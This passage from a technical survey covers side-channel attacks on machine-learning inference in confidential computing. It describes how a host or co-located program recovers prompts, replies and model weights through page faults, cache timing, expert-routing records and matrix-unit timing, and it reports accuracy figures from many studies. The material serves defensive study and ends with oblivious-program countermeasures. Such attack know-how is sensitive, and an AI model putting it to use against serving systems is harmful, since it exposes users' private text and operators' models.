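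The study's highest data rate, 497 kilobits a second, came from a malicious program inside the virtual machine that deliberately signalled to the host through ciphertext changes. This rate shows how quickly a host can read such signals, not how much a non-malicious program leaks.

### From private retrieval to prompts

The retrieval experiment is the closest of these to AI inference because a tokenizer also looks up entries in a table. An unprotected tokenizer on AMD hardware would probably leak similarly, but Zhang and colleagues did not test a language model, and Hornetz and colleagues tested only Intel processors. Two of the cache-line channels in TDXRay depend on how Intel's hardware handles a host's attempt to read protected memory, so the prompt-recovery figures do not transfer directly to SEV-SNP.

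*Lost in the Pages* (2025) suggests that page-level records can reveal a lot on SEV-SNP even without cache timing. The paper describes recovering confidential code from a single recording of an interpreter for WebAssembly, a portable program format. The interpreter uses a different routine for each type of instruction, so the pages it visits help identify the instructions. Cache probing could distinguish routines that share a page, but the study did not include it.

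The attack on website counts is less relevant to a tokenizer. It worked because the program combined many users' entries in one table, so an attacker's fake entries could change how the program handled the real one. A tokenizer normally uses a fixed vocabulary and processes each prompt separately. The ciphertext result has wider implications, because an oblivious tokenizer could hide every address it uses and still leak information on AMD processors that let the host see which memory blocks have changed.

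## Models that choose a path for each input

A tokenizer does only a small part of a language model's work, and the matrix multiplications that follow it normally read the same addresses for every input. Some models and serving systems instead choose a path for each input, so their memory accesses depend on it. A decision tree does little except choose a path. A mixture-of-experts language model sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, and some serving systems skip every neuron whose output would be zero. Both methods make inference faster and cheaper by skipping work.

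### How much memory a choice covers

Each ReLU branch in the small networks described earlier decided whether to write a single number, and the compiler determined whether a page-level observer could see the difference. In a large language model, one choice can decide whether the program reads thousands or even millions of weights. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, give the size of a neuron's weights in several models, and Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, give the size of an expert. At two bytes per weight, the amounts of memory are:

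| Choice | Data that only one outcome touches | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a ReLU writes a zero | one number, usually 4 bytes | a sixteenth of a cache line |
| Whether to use a neuron in Llama-2-7b | 4,096 weights | 8,192 bytes, or 2 pages |
| Whether to use an expert in DeepSeek-V2 Lite | 8.65 million weights | 17.3 million bytes, or about 4,200 pages |

An 8,192-byte block holding one neuron's weights contains at least one whole page wherever it starts in memory, and no other neuron's weights can share that page. A host that sees a fault on that page therefore knows the program used that neuron. Experts are so large that even a record of which one-megabyte blocks were accessed would show which experts ran, provided each expert's weights are stored together.

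### Decision trees

A decision tree makes a prediction by comparing one feature of the input, such as a patient's age, with a threshold at each node and then going left or right. It stops at a leaf, which holds the prediction. The features, thresholds and layout make up the entire model, so someone who chooses the inputs and sees which branch is taken at every node can work out the whole model.

In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) extracted decision trees protected by Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. Their attacker controls the host and also queries the service as a customer. It receives only the answer, without confidence scores, and knows the plausible range of each feature. If changing one feature switches the branch taken at a node, the node tests that feature. The attacker then locates the threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Ten halvings narrow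 a range of 100 to about 0.1.

Each query also reveals which branch the input took at all the other nodes on its path, so the number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of leaves. In an earlier attack that used only the model's answers, it grows with the square of the number of leaves.

Sander and colleagues trained ten trees with 17 to 469 nodes on public datasets and tested the reconstruction method on them. Each copy took between 55 and 20,632 queries and gave the same answers as the original throughout the data. The answer-only attack copied only one tree perfectly, using 28,088 queries, while the reconstruction method needed 4,090 for the same tree. For several other trees, the answer-only attack used fewer queries but produced a worse copy.

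These tests ran the reconstruction method as stand-alone software, and the researchers demonstrated the hardware side separately. Page faults alone would not have been enough, because the argument about large blocks of memory does not apply to trees. The OpenCV and mlpack libraries run the same short piece of code at every node, so left and right turns use the same code page, and the page record only showed when the tree was running.

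On AMD's hardware, the researchers saw the turns by interrupting the program after each instruction and reading performance counters that track branches. On Intel's, they used the processor's branch history, which holds traces of the last 194 jumps and is kept when the processor leaves the enclave. With mlpack, leaving the enclave fills 103 of these entries and each node fills nine. The remaining 91 entries are enough for a path through 11 nodes. Six of the ten test trees are deeper than that, but the researchers expect that an existing technique for reading older history would remove the limit.

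The leak also depends on the compiler, as it does for ReLU. OpenCV was vulnerable on SGX only in debug builds, which developers use for testing. The release build compiled with GCC was still vulnerable on AMD's hardware, while the one compiled with Clang did not contain the branch. *TrEEStealer* is therefore strong evidence that a host can steal a whole tree, but it shows little about how much page faults reveal on their own.

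### Neurons that the program skips

Page faults are enough on their own when a serving system skips inactive neurons. In a transformer, each layer contains a feed-forward network whose neurons produce activations a₁, a₂, …, aₘ. The network then combines them as

y = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

where each d is a list of several thousand weights belonging to one neuron. If an activation is zero, its term adds nothing, and the program can save time by not reading that neuron's weights. Many activations are zero in models that use ReLU. In the ReLU models that Jo and colleagues profiled, the average neuron was active for between 1.5% and 26% of tokens, depending on the model.

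Whether a neuron is active is the same kind of bit that the *PRIVADO* classifier used, but here the program's optimisation turns it into a page access. Jo and colleagues attacked PowerInfer, a serving system with this optimisation, inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. The host located the weights of selected first-layer neurons by combining page faults with the disk reads it observed from the virtual machine. It then watched for page faults on those weights.

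Fifteen yes-or-no bits could in principle distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tokens, slightly more than the smallest vocabulary tested. But observing whether a neuron is active gives a full bit of information only if the neuron is active for half of all tokens. A neuron that is active for 2% of them gives about 0.14 bits on average. This helps explain why OPT-6.7b, the model with the fewest active neurons, required monitoring 80 or more neurons, while about 30 were enough for the others. The choice of neurons also matters, since monitoring 100 randomly chosen neurons in OPT-6.7b recovered almost nothing.

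To turn the bits into text, the attacker runs its own copy of the model. At each position, the copy ranks the possible next tokens by likelihood, and the attacker accepts the first one that would have produced the observed pattern. Jo and colleagues scored the recovered text with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share and gives a perfect match a score of 1. With 100 neurons, prompts and replies scored above 0.95 for all five models and all five datasets.

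Monitoring up to 100 neurons lengthened the model's running time by 3.7% to 7.2%, whereas monitoring the whole first layer would have lengthened it by 33% to 114%.

With fewer neurons, several tokens can match the same pattern, and the most likely one is chosen. In one example with 40 neurons, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001".

### Conditions for the neuron attack

The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights but does not need to query the service, so the attack could work against a company that runs a public model privately. Private fine-tuning offered little protection. The researchers adapted each of the five models with a small set of extra weights that the attacker did not have, and the attack still scored at least 0.98 on four of them with 200 neurons.

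Moving part of the work to a GPU had mixed effects. In one test, the most frequently active half of the neurons ran on the GPU, where the host could not observe them. The score was still 1.0 for three models with only 50 of the remaining neurons. It was 0.90 for Nemotron-3-8B with 400 neurons, and it fell to 0.03 for OPT-6.7b because that model's informative neurons had moved to the GPU.

Two of the five models, Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b, do not use ReLU, and few of their activations are exactly zero. The researchers modified PowerInfer to discard the smallest half of the activations in these two models, as some published optimisations do. The attack also assumes that each user has a separate virtual machine and that the model runs on CPUs. A service that runs its whole model on GPUs, or does not skip neurons, would not have this leak.

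The result is limited in those ways, but it requires no cache measurements because each neuron has at least one page to itself. Hornetz and colleagues needed cache measurements for the tokenizer, where many tokens share a page.

### From expert choices to text

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router scores the experts in each layer and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. An expert fills thousands of memory pages, so an observer can notice its use much more easily than a single neuron's. *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) examines how much an observer could learn from a perfect record of these choices.

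One experiment used gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers of 32 experts each and uses four experts per layer for every token. The attacker sees which four ran in each layer, but not the router's scores or the numbers the experts compute. The researchers ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model to collect examples, and tested on another 10 million.

A small neural network given the routing choices for one token at a time identified 63.1% of tokens. A transformer given the choices for 32 consecutive tokens identified 91.2%, and the correct token was among its top ten predictions 94.8% of the time. The sequence helps because each word limits which words are likely to appear near it, and because the router's choices in deeper layers depend on a token's context as well as the token itself.

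Nuriyev and Kulp also replaced a growing fraction of the recorded experts with random ones to imitate measurement errors. Accuracy fell, but the attack still recovered some text. They plotted the decline but did not test the errors of any particular side channel.

Other conditions also favoured the attacker. The researchers trained and tested on the same model, always used all 24 layers, and did not systematically measure performance on sequences longer than 32 tokens. The 91.2% is therefore a good estimate of how much the choices reveal, but not of how much an attacker would recover from a real machine.

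### Why 363 bits are not 363 bits of text

There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so one layer's choice carries at most log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits. Over 24 layers, the limit is 24 × 15.1 ≈ 363 bits per token. The router would reach this limit only if it used all 35,960 combinations equally often and chose independently in every layer.

Some combinations are much more common than others. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the entropy of each layer's choices, which measures how unpredictable they are, and the estimates for the 24 layers added up to 206 bits. Identifying one token in gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most log₂ 201,088 ≈ 17.6 bits.

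The 206-bit total includes a lot of repetition. If two layers always chose the same experts, adding their entropies would count the same information twice. Nuriyev and Kulp found substantial overlap between layers, especially among the first seven. The total also includes variation due to context, because the same word can go to different experts in different sentences. This makes the choices less predictable without revealing more about the word itself.

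Apart from small numerical errors, the text determines the model's choices of path, so the choices cannot contain more information than the text. A sequence of 32 tokens contains at most 32 × 17.6 ≈ 564 bits, and ordinary text contains far fewer because much of it is predictable. Adding up 206 bits for each token would give 6,592 bits, an overcount by a factor of more than 11.

The larger figures still help explain the result. A single layer has only 35,960 possible choices, too few to distinguish every token even under ideal conditions. The 24 layers together have more than enough combinations, and the repetition among them lets an attacker tolerate some errors.

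### Measuring expert choices on a processor and a GPU

Ding and colleagues measured the choices through side channels, mainly on DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 26 layers with 64 experts each and uses six experts per layer for every token. While reading a prompt, the program groups the tokens by expert and runs the experts one after another. An observer can therefore learn how many tokens each expert received, which Ding and colleagues call the expert's load, but not which tokens they were. While writing a reply, the model processes one token at a time, so an observer can learn which experts each token used.

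The loads depend on the subject of the prompt. Of the model's 1,664 experts, 353 had significantly different loads for prompts about the common cold than for prompts about haemophilia, but only 85 differed significantly between prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer.

The researchers used four channels, two on the main processor and two on the GPU:

| | Main processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of each expert's load | use of the first- and second-level caches over time | performance counters |
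| Correlation with the true loads | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Evidence of which experts ran | which experts' pages had returned to memory | which address translations the GPU had stored |
| Experts identified correctly | 99.2% | 94.3% |

The page method on the CPU resembles Flush+Reload but tracks whole pages instead of cache lines. The attacker gets a page from each expert evicted from memory, and later measures which pages have returned. Ordinary Flush+Reload would fail because an expert is larger than the cache, so loading one evicts the evidence of earlier experts. Tracking pages is coarser but works better because main memory has room for evidence of all six experts. Unlike the page-fault channel, the page method does not require control of the host.

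The GPU method is less accurate because each stored translation covers a 32-megabyte block of memory, and neighbouring experts share some of these blocks. An idle expert between two active ones can therefore appear active. Ding and colleagues attribute a 3.4% error rate to this ambiguity.

### Side-channel records compared with direct logs

Ding and colleagues trained their classifiers on choices logged directly by the model's software, and then tested them on both logged and measured choices. One task was to identify which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentioned. The other was to reconstruct the tokens of a reply:

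| Source of the record | Illness identified | Reply tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Direct log | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| Side channels on the main processor | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Side channels on the GPU | 99.8% | 82.5% |

Small errors in the record have little effect on the reconstruction because each token involves 26 × 6 = 156 expert choices. At 99.2% accuracy, about one choice per token is wrong on average, and the reconstruction loses less than one percentage point. At 94.3%, about nine are wrong and the loss is 11 points.

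The 99.8% in the paper's abstract applies to short prompts that follow a fixed template, such as a form with a blank for the illness. When the wording varied freely, classifiers using direct logs identified the illness in 56.5% of short prompts and 68.8% of long ones, compared with 0.9% for guessing. The rates were higher for another model, Qwen1.5-MoE, at 74.4% and 94.5%. For a small model with only four experts per layer, both rates were below 10%.

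Reply recovery also depended on the training examples, falling to between 68% and 86% when the classifier had learned from replies on a different subject. As with the other attacks on text, some errors were easy to miss. For example, the recovered text of a reply about NVIDIA gave the year 1999 as 1989.

Ding and colleagues' 93.6% is not comparable with Nuriyev and Kulp's 63.1% for single tokens. Ding and colleagues scored higher with a simpler classifier, but DeepSeek-V2 Lite makes more choices per token, with an upper limit of about 680 bits compared with 363. They also tested on replies that contained at most about 40,000 different tokens, while Nuriyev and Kulp used general web text and a vocabulary five times as large.

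### What the expert attacks assume

Ding and colleagues' CPU attacker runs on the same core as the model and shares the memory that holds the model's library. Their GPU attacker also shares the library and can read the performance counters. These conditions are plausible on a shared workstation, but not between separate confidential virtual machines or on an H100 in protected mode.

Activity from other users makes some of the measurements less accurate. When three other programs ran the same model at the same time, the proportion of experts identified correctly fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU. Ding and colleagues do not report how much text an attacker could recover at these accuracies.

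A large service also processes many users' tokens together. If six of 64 experts ran for each token, and the choices were independent and evenly spread, the chance that none of 50 tokens used a given expert would be (58/64)⁵⁰, or about 0.7%. Nearly every expert would run, so knowing which ones did would reveal almost nothing about any one user. The number of tokens each expert handled would still vary, but it would depend on all the users' text.

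Two other attacks avoid some of these requirements but have narrower goals. *PolicySniff* (2026) also exploits the way a GPU runs experts separately, but does not use performance counters. It infers which authorisation setting an AI agent is using, not the user's text. *GATEBLEED* (2025) relies on how a processor's matrix unit saves power when idle. In a small test model with two experts, it identified the active expert every time, at least when one expert had eight or more extra layers. The models that Ding and colleagues tested have experts of equal size, so an attacker could not use this difference there.

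### Coarser counts and padding

An observer who sees only rough counts of each expert's use can still learn something about the input. *CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) measured how much, using a model that processes DNA. In this system, a laboratory keeps the DNA sequence and the router on its own machine and sends encrypted work to rented GPUs that hold the experts. Whoever distributes the work cannot read the sequence but must know how many tokens each expert receives, which is the same quantity as Ding and colleagues' load.

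The model has 24 layers with eight experts each, so a request produces 192 token counts, one per expert in each layer. The system rounds each count up to a multiple of 256. In a request of 1,024 tokens, with two experts per token, an even split would give each expert 1,024 × 2 / 8 = 256 tokens. The rounded counts therefore show little more than which experts received more than an even share. A simple classifier still had 54.9% accuracy in identifying which of 16 bacteria the DNA came from, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

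The rounding hides less when the request is longer. With 256 tokens, an even share is 64 tokens per expert, so nearly every expert needs one block, and accuracy was no better than chance in a version of the test with 12 bacteria. With 4,096 tokens, accuracy on the 16 bacteria rose to 78.8%.

Yang and Liu then padded the counts with dummy tokens, so that every expert in a layer appeared as busy as the busiest one. This leaves only one number per layer for an observer to see. They tried it with blocks of 256 tokens and with finer blocks of 16:

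| Counts visible to the observer | Accuracy, 1,024 tokens | Accuracy, 4,096 tokens | Amount of work sent, compared with no padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every expert, blocks of 256 | 54.9% | 78.8% | 1 |
| Busiest expert only, blocks of 16 | 25.0% | 43.8% | 0.95 and 1.12 |
| Busiest expert only, blocks of 256 | 8.9% | 23.3% | 1.38 and 1.22 |

Smaller blocks reduce the overhead because they waste less space, but they reveal the remaining number more precisely. With blocks of 256, the accuracy for 1,024 tokens is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. In the prototype, this padding increased the time for such a request from 6.85 to 8.23 seconds.

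Yang and Liu took the counts directly from their system, but someone observing cache or page activity would have a noisier record. Choosing among 16 bacteria is much easier than reconstructing a prompt, so a record that fails this test would probably be of little use for recovering text. The 23.3% result for longer requests shows that one number per layer can still leak information about the input. To remove the leak completely, the counts must be the same for every possible input, which for 1,024 tokens means sending 2.71 times as much work.

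## How much of the full trace each channel keeps

A page record can be enough to identify which expert a model used, but even a cache-line record may not show which way a ReLU branch went. Information theory makes such cases comparable by treating each channel's record as a function of the full address trace, usually with noise added, and measuring how many bits of information about the secret the record keeps.

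### Records as functions of the trace

*Rigorous Analysis of Software Countermeasures against Cache Attacks* (Doychev and Köpf, 2016) defines observers by how much of each address they can see. The full address trace includes every bit, but an observer who can only identify blocks of 2ᵇ bytes misses the last b bits of each address. An observer who sees only 4,096-byte (2¹²) pages therefore misses the last 12 bits, and one who sees only 64-byte (2⁶) cache lines misses the last six.

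Many channels also lose consecutive repeats. For memory blocks A, B, C and D, an observer who cannot count repeated accesses records both AABCDDC and ABBBCCDDCC as ABCDC. Page faults lose these repeats because a page stays available after the first fault. Jo and colleagues list an even coarser record for Intel TDX, where the host can wait to supply each page until the virtual machine first needs it. That record includes only the first access to each page, so the page sequence 5, 9, 5, 7, 9 becomes 5, 9, 7.

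An observer with an ideal cache-line view can compute the page view by dropping six more address bits, so the line view always contains at least as much information. Real channels are harder to rank. Page faults and Prime+Probe on the first-level cache reveal different parts of an address, so an observer cannot compute either record from the other. An instruction-level page trace includes the number of accesses, which a line record without repeats omits, but not their locations within the page. Which of these two records reveals more depends on the program.

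An observer with the full trace could compute any of these records, apart from the noise. None of them can therefore reveal more than the full trace does, as long as the secret affects the record only through the trace. If S is the secret, T the full trace and O the observer's record, then

I(S; O) ≤ I(S; T)

where I, the mutual information, is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Textbooks call this the data processing inequality, and it covers anything the observer does with the record afterwards. That includes repairing the record with a language model, whose knowledge of likely sentences comes from other texts.

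### Counting the possible records

Counting the possible records gives the simplest limit on a leak. If the secret can lead to N different records while everything public stays the same, a record reveals at most log₂ N bits about the secret. In the earlier example of four ReLU neurons and two inputs, only 11 of the 16 four-bit patterns could occur, so even the full trace revealed at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits.

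Seeing a channel's record multiplies an observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try by at most N, the number of possible records. With 1,000 equally likely secrets and eight possible records, the chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to at most 8 in 1,000.

Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when a rare leak is severe. Suppose a program has 1,024 equally likely inputs and takes a special path for just one of them. Observing which path the program takes reveals about 0.011 bits on average, but when a user sends that one input, the observer learns all ten bits of it.

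*CacheAudit* (Doychev, Feld and colleagues, 2013) presents a tool that computes limits of this kind from a compiled program and a description of the cache. The tool covers all possible runs instead of testing examples, so a result of zero proves that the program does not leak, provided the cache description is right. A positive result is only an upper limit, because the tool may count records that never occur.

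Doychev and Köpf extended the tool and used it to analyze a table lookup in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library. The table held eight values of 384 bytes each, and the secret determined which one the program read. OpenSSL's programmers had interleaved the values so that corresponding bytes of all eight shared a cache line. Someone observing only cache lines therefore learned nothing about the secret, but someone observing the full trace could see which value the program read. The CacheBleed attack had already shown that this difference mattered, by distinguishing four-byte blocks within a line on some processors. OpenSSL's programmers responded with a version whose data accesses are the same for every secret. CacheBleed is a good reason to judge code by the full trace, even when no current channel can record it.

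The tool calculated that the interleaved lookup leaked up to 1,152 bits to an observer of the full trace. It counted three bits for each of the 384 bytes, but the true limit for one lookup is three bits because every byte reveals the same choice among eight values. Adding up the entropies of a language model's expert choices overcounts in the same way.

*CacheQL* (Yuan, Liu and Wang, 2022) measures the leak from the whole trace together. It trains a neural network to distinguish the traces of different secrets, then uses the network's accuracy to estimate the mutual information between secrets and traces. For an encryption program with a 128-bit key, *CacheQL* reported a leak of 128.0 bits, where an earlier tool had reported 413.6. Its estimates come from example runs, so a result of zero does not rule out a leak. It was tested on cryptographic libraries and an image decoder, not on neural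 networks.

### A layer of n branches

A simple layer shows how the location of code affects each channel. Suppose a program handles n neurons in a loop and takes one of two equally likely code paths for each. If the choices are independent, the layer contains n secret bits, and the full trace reveals all of them.

If the loop is on page L and the two paths are on pages A and B, each neuron adds either L then A or L then B to the page-fault record, so the record keeps all n bits.

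The page-fault channel keeps less of the trace for ReLU's "assign-or-nothing" pattern. If the code that writes a zero is on page A and the program otherwise continues on page L, only the writes cause a page change. With 1 for a write and 0 for no write, the patterns 1101 and 1011 both produce L, A, L, A, L, A, L. The page-fault record therefore shows how many neurons caused a write, but not which ones. For 50 neurons there are 51 possible counts, so the record reveals at most log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 bits out of 50, and 3.9 bits on average.

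If everything is on one page but the two paths are on different cache lines, the page-fault record is the same for every secret, so it reveals nothing about the secret. A cache-line record keeps n bits if the observer checks the cache after every neuron. If the observer checks only once, at the end, the record shows only whether the program used each path at least once. With 50 neurons, the program will almost certainly have used both, so the record reveals almost nothing.

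If both paths are on one cache line, line numbers do not distinguish them either. An instruction-level page trace still keeps n bits if one path has more instructions than the other and the observer can tell where each neuron begins, for example by seeing a read from a separate data page.

| Location of the two paths | Page faults | Cache lines, checked once at the end | Cache lines, checked after every neuron | Instruction-level page trace |
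|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pages, both separate from the loop | n bits | almost 0 | n bits | n bits |
| One on the loop's page, one on another page | at most log₂(n + 1) bits | almost 0 | n bits | n bits |
| One page, different lines | 0 | almost 0 | n bits | n bits if the paths differ in length |
| One line | 0 | 0 | 0 | n bits if the paths differ in length |

Doychev and Köpf found an example in the cryptographic library Libgcrypt, where a short branch depends on one bit of a secret key. With 64-byte cache lines and compiler optimisation on, an observer who could see which lines of code were accessed, but could not count repeated accesses to the same line, learned nothing from the branch. The same observer learned the bit when the lines were 32 bytes and optimisation was off, because one path through the branch then used an extra line.

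### The cost of errors

Suppose an observer reads each bit with a 5% chance of error, and the errors are independent. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, each reading carries

1 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.71 bits

so 50 neurons yield about 36 bits instead of 50. An error rate of 5% costs 29% of the information because the observer doesn't know which readings are wrong. If 5% of the readings were simply missing, and the observer knew which, the loss would be only 5%.

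Channels that miss most events keep much less of the full trace. When Wang and colleagues combined cache and memory-chip timing, they detected one branch 14.6% of the times it was taken, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. If the program took that branch half the time, each observation would give between 0.05 and 0.08 bits of information about whether it was taken.

Taking the majority of three independent readings reduces a 5% error rate to about 0.7%, and the result carries 0.94 bits. An observer can repeat a measurement of weights, which stay the same between requests, but a private prompt may pass through the model only once. Sometimes a single pass includes repetition. Ding and colleagues had 156 expert choices for each token, so they could tolerate a few errors.

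### Can a practical channel match the full trace?

Grover and colleagues used full traces to identify the class of an image, and said that similar attacks were possible with page faults or cache timing. That claim, like any claim that a practical channel can do what the full trace does, depends on four premises:

1. The secret changes the full trace.
2. The channel preserves the change.
3. The observer can tell which neuron, token or expert the change belongs to.
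4. The resulting features are sufficient for the observer's goal.

#### The secret changes the trace

The evidence for this premise is strong for tokenizers, expert routing and systems that skip inactive neurons. It is weaker for activation functions, because the compiler may remove the branch. The premise does not hold for ordinary matrix multiplication.

#### The channel preserves the change

Page faults omit much of the full address trace. Grover and colleagues note that a host can restrict an enclave to a few pages at a time, perhaps just one, which exposes more of its page changes but still doesn't reveal which path the program took within a page. In their one example of a visible ReLU branch, one outcome visits an extra page, and a record of these visits may show only how many neurons took that path. Page faults alone also didn't reveal which branches the program took in Sander and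 colleagues' decision trees.

In other programs, coarse records lose very little that matters. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Automated Side Channel Analysis of Media Software with Manifold Learning*, compared three views of the same runs. They recorded memory accesses with an instrumentation tool, reduced the addresses to four-byte blocks, cache lines or pages, and trained neural networks to reconstruct the original photographs, speech and text:

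| Test of the reconstruction | 4-byte blocks | Cache lines | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face matched to the original photograph | 45.4% | 43.5% | 44.5% |
| Speaker identified among 184 | 29.1% | 28.8% | 23.2% |
| Words predicted in image captions | 43.4% | 42.6% | 42.1% |
| Words predicted in everyday dialogue | 38.1% | 37.4% | 37.6% |

Only speaker identification was clearly worse with pages than with cache lines. Scores for faces were slightly higher with pages, but the page view is derived from the line view and cannot contain more information, so the difference must come from training or chance. The scores measure what one kind of neural network could extract, not how much information each view contains.

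These page records were also better than those page faults provide, because they came from noise-free traces and apparently kept repeated accesses to the same page. The programs were an image decoder, an audio and video converter and a spell checker, all of which do far more input-dependent work than a matrix multiplication. The experiment is good evidence that page-level records can be enough, but it does not show that page faults would have been enough for the 2018 attack on ReLU.

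#### The observer can assign the change

With the full trace, it is often easy to tell which neuron a memory access belongs to, because the program handles neurons in a fixed order or keeps their data at different addresses. The network that Spielman and colleagues attacked called the exponential routine once per neuron, so each call's place in the sequence identified the neuron. Jo and colleagues and Hornetz and colleagues first had to locate the relevant weights or vocabulary entries in memory.

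Gao and colleagues' attack on the embedding table lost the order of prompt tokens. If every order of 24 different tokens were equally likely, this would lose log₂ 24! ≈ 79 bits. A 24-token prompt from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can contain up to 24 × 15 = 360 bits, so most of the possible information remained. Real sentences also have far fewer plausible orders, so a language model could often restore the right one.

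Busy services make assignment harder, because they process several users' tokens together. None of the prompt-recovery studies tested a large service of this kind.

#### The features are sufficient

The amount of information an observer needs depends on the goal. Identifying one of ten equally common image classes takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. By Fano's inequality, a record must contain a minimum of about 3.0 bits to allow the 97% accuracy that Grover and colleagues achieved on handwritten digits, and about 1.5 bits to allow their 71% on small photographs.

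The classifier seems to have extracted those three bits from 50 or 550 recorded bits per digit. A channel that lost most of the recorded bits might therefore still reveal the digit, if the surviving bits were informative. This makes the claim about page faults more plausible, but the claim still needs to be tested by measurement.

Some goals need much more information. Spielman and colleagues could not recover the weights of a second-layer neuron because the features did not contain the signs needed to do so, and a better recording of the same calls would not have helped.

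#### Studies that meet all four premises

The attacks by Jo et al. and Hornetz et al. meet all four premises for text inside Intel TDX, and the attack by Spielman et al. meets them for the first-layer weights of a small network in SGX. The attacks by Gao et al., Weiss et al. and Ding et al. meet them for text on shared machines without such protection, with varying accuracy. In most of these cases, a single choice selected either a large block of memory or a table entry whose location helped identify it. There is no comparable evidence that the attack by Grover et al. works without the full trace.

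Ding and colleagues came closest to comparing a side channel with the full trace on one AI model. They compared side-channel records with direct logs, but the logs contained only the expert choices, so the comparison measures only how much of that one feature was lost.

### Leaks that bypass the address trace

The full address trace is an upper limit on what a side channel can reveal only if the secret affects the observer's record through addresses alone. This fails when the time an instruction takes depends on the numbers it processes, because two runs can then have identical address traces but different durations.

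*THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a unit in some server processors that multiplies small matrices. A program with 1,000 multiplications took an average of 54,005 processor cycles when the matrices contained no zeros, 45,953 when half of the numbers were zeros, and 38,747 when all were zeros. The researchers suspect that the unit saves work by skipping zeros.

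This timing can reveal which of a model's weights are zero. Changing an input from zero to another number slows the multiplication only if the corresponding weight is nonzero. Dizani and colleagues measured the response times of a single-layer network while varying its inputs. After 50 minutes, they had correctly identified which of 64 weights were zero. The attacking program needed no special privileges, no shared cache and no access to the network's answers.

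The result disproves any general claim that the full address trace contains everything a software observer can learn. However, the attack is a very slow way to steal a large model. At 76.8 bits an hour, it would take about 25 years to find the zeros in one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, and it would reveal nothing about the sizes of the other weights. The effect was clearly measurable only after the unit had been idle, which may make a busy service harder to attack.

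*GATEBLEED*, by some of the same researchers, examines timing differences in the same unit that have a different cause. AMX powers down in five stages when a program stops using it. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles when the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 after a long pause. The researchers found that changing the numbers in the matrices did not affect these stages. This is compatible with THOR's finding, because THOR measures smaller differences that appear while the unit is in a low-power state.

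The power-down delay reveals how recently a program used the unit, and therefore which path it took. The full address trace also contains that path, since it includes every instruction the program executes. *GATEBLEED*, unlike THOR, is therefore not an exception to the upper limit. *GATEBLEED* does defeat a defence that only makes both paths take equally long. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers padded the shorter path with instructions that do nothing, and an observer on the same core could still tell which path the network had taken in 99.7% of cases.

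The signal depends on a large difference between the paths. In the test model with two experts, *GATEBLEED* identified the active one only 69% of the time when they differed by three layers, and 46% of the time, no better than guessing, when they differed by two. The researchers also inferred with 81% accuracy whether a sentence had been in the model's training data. They had trained that model on only 784 sentences and designed it so that training sentences tended to go to the smaller expert. An observer of the full trace could draw the same inference by seeing which expert's code and weights the model accessed.

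Visible ciphertext, which Zhang and colleagues exploited on AMD SEV-SNP, is another exception to the upper limit. Two runs can write to the same addresses but differ in whether the stored values change, and an address trace does not include those values.

### The channels side by side

The published results cannot be used to rank the channels, because the attacks had different targets and goals. The last column marks the results that come from attacks on cryptographic keys or ordinary programs.

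| Channel | Location | Order | Noise | Access needed | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full address trace | exact byte | complete | none | an instrumented copy of the program | image class: 97% for digits, 71% for photographs (Grover and colleagues) |
| Memory bus | one cache line, only when data moves to or from memory | kept for those transfers | some accesses missing | physical access, with control of the host for some techniques | most of the sensitive data in two ordinary programs (Lee and colleagues) |
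| Page faults | one page | kept between pages, repeats lost | almost none | host | text with a BLEU score above 0.95, from skipped neurons (Jo and colleagues) |
| Page-table status bits | one page | unknown between checks | low | host | a complete 512-bit cryptographic key (Van Bulck and colleagues) |
| Instruction-level page trace | one page, plus instruction counts | complete at page level | almost none | host | first-layer weights of a small network, with an average error below 1% (Spielman and colleagues) |
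| Cache timing with shared memory | one cache line | kept for replies, lost for prompts | moderate | a program that can open the model file | 94.8% average character match for replies (Gao and colleagues) |
| Cache timing without shared data | one of 64 cache sets | kept between tokens | high | a program on the same core | same meaning in 49% to 96% of replies, in controlled tests (Weiss and colleagues) |
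| Page blocking with cache probing | one cache line | nearly complete | low | host | 57% and 63% of prompts exactly right, for two models (Hornetz and colleagues) |
| Cache and page use by experts | one expert | kept for replies, lost for prompts | low on a quiet machine | a program on the same core that shares the model's library | 92.8% of reply tokens (Ding and colleagues) |
| Matrix-unit timing that depends on values | none | none | high, so the attack needs many measurements | a program on the same server that can query the model | the zeros among 64 weights (Dizani and colleagues) |
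| Matrix-unit timing that depends on recent use | none | coarse | low for large differences between paths | a program on the same core that can query the model | the active expert of two, every time, if they differ by at least eight layers (*GATEBLEED*) |

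## Defences that give every input the same trace

The page record, the cache-line record and the instruction counts can all be worked out from the full address trace. If the full trace is the same for every secret input, these coarser records are too, and an attacker learns nothing about the input from them. Programmers can make the trace the same for every input in a conventional image network with about 1% extra running time. Hiding a table lookup slows the lookup much more, but a language model does so few lookups that the total delay can still be small.

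A program is oblivious if its trace T(p, s) is the same for every secret s, where p is everything public, such as the size of the input. In the earlier notation, I(S; T) = 0, so I(S; O) = 0.

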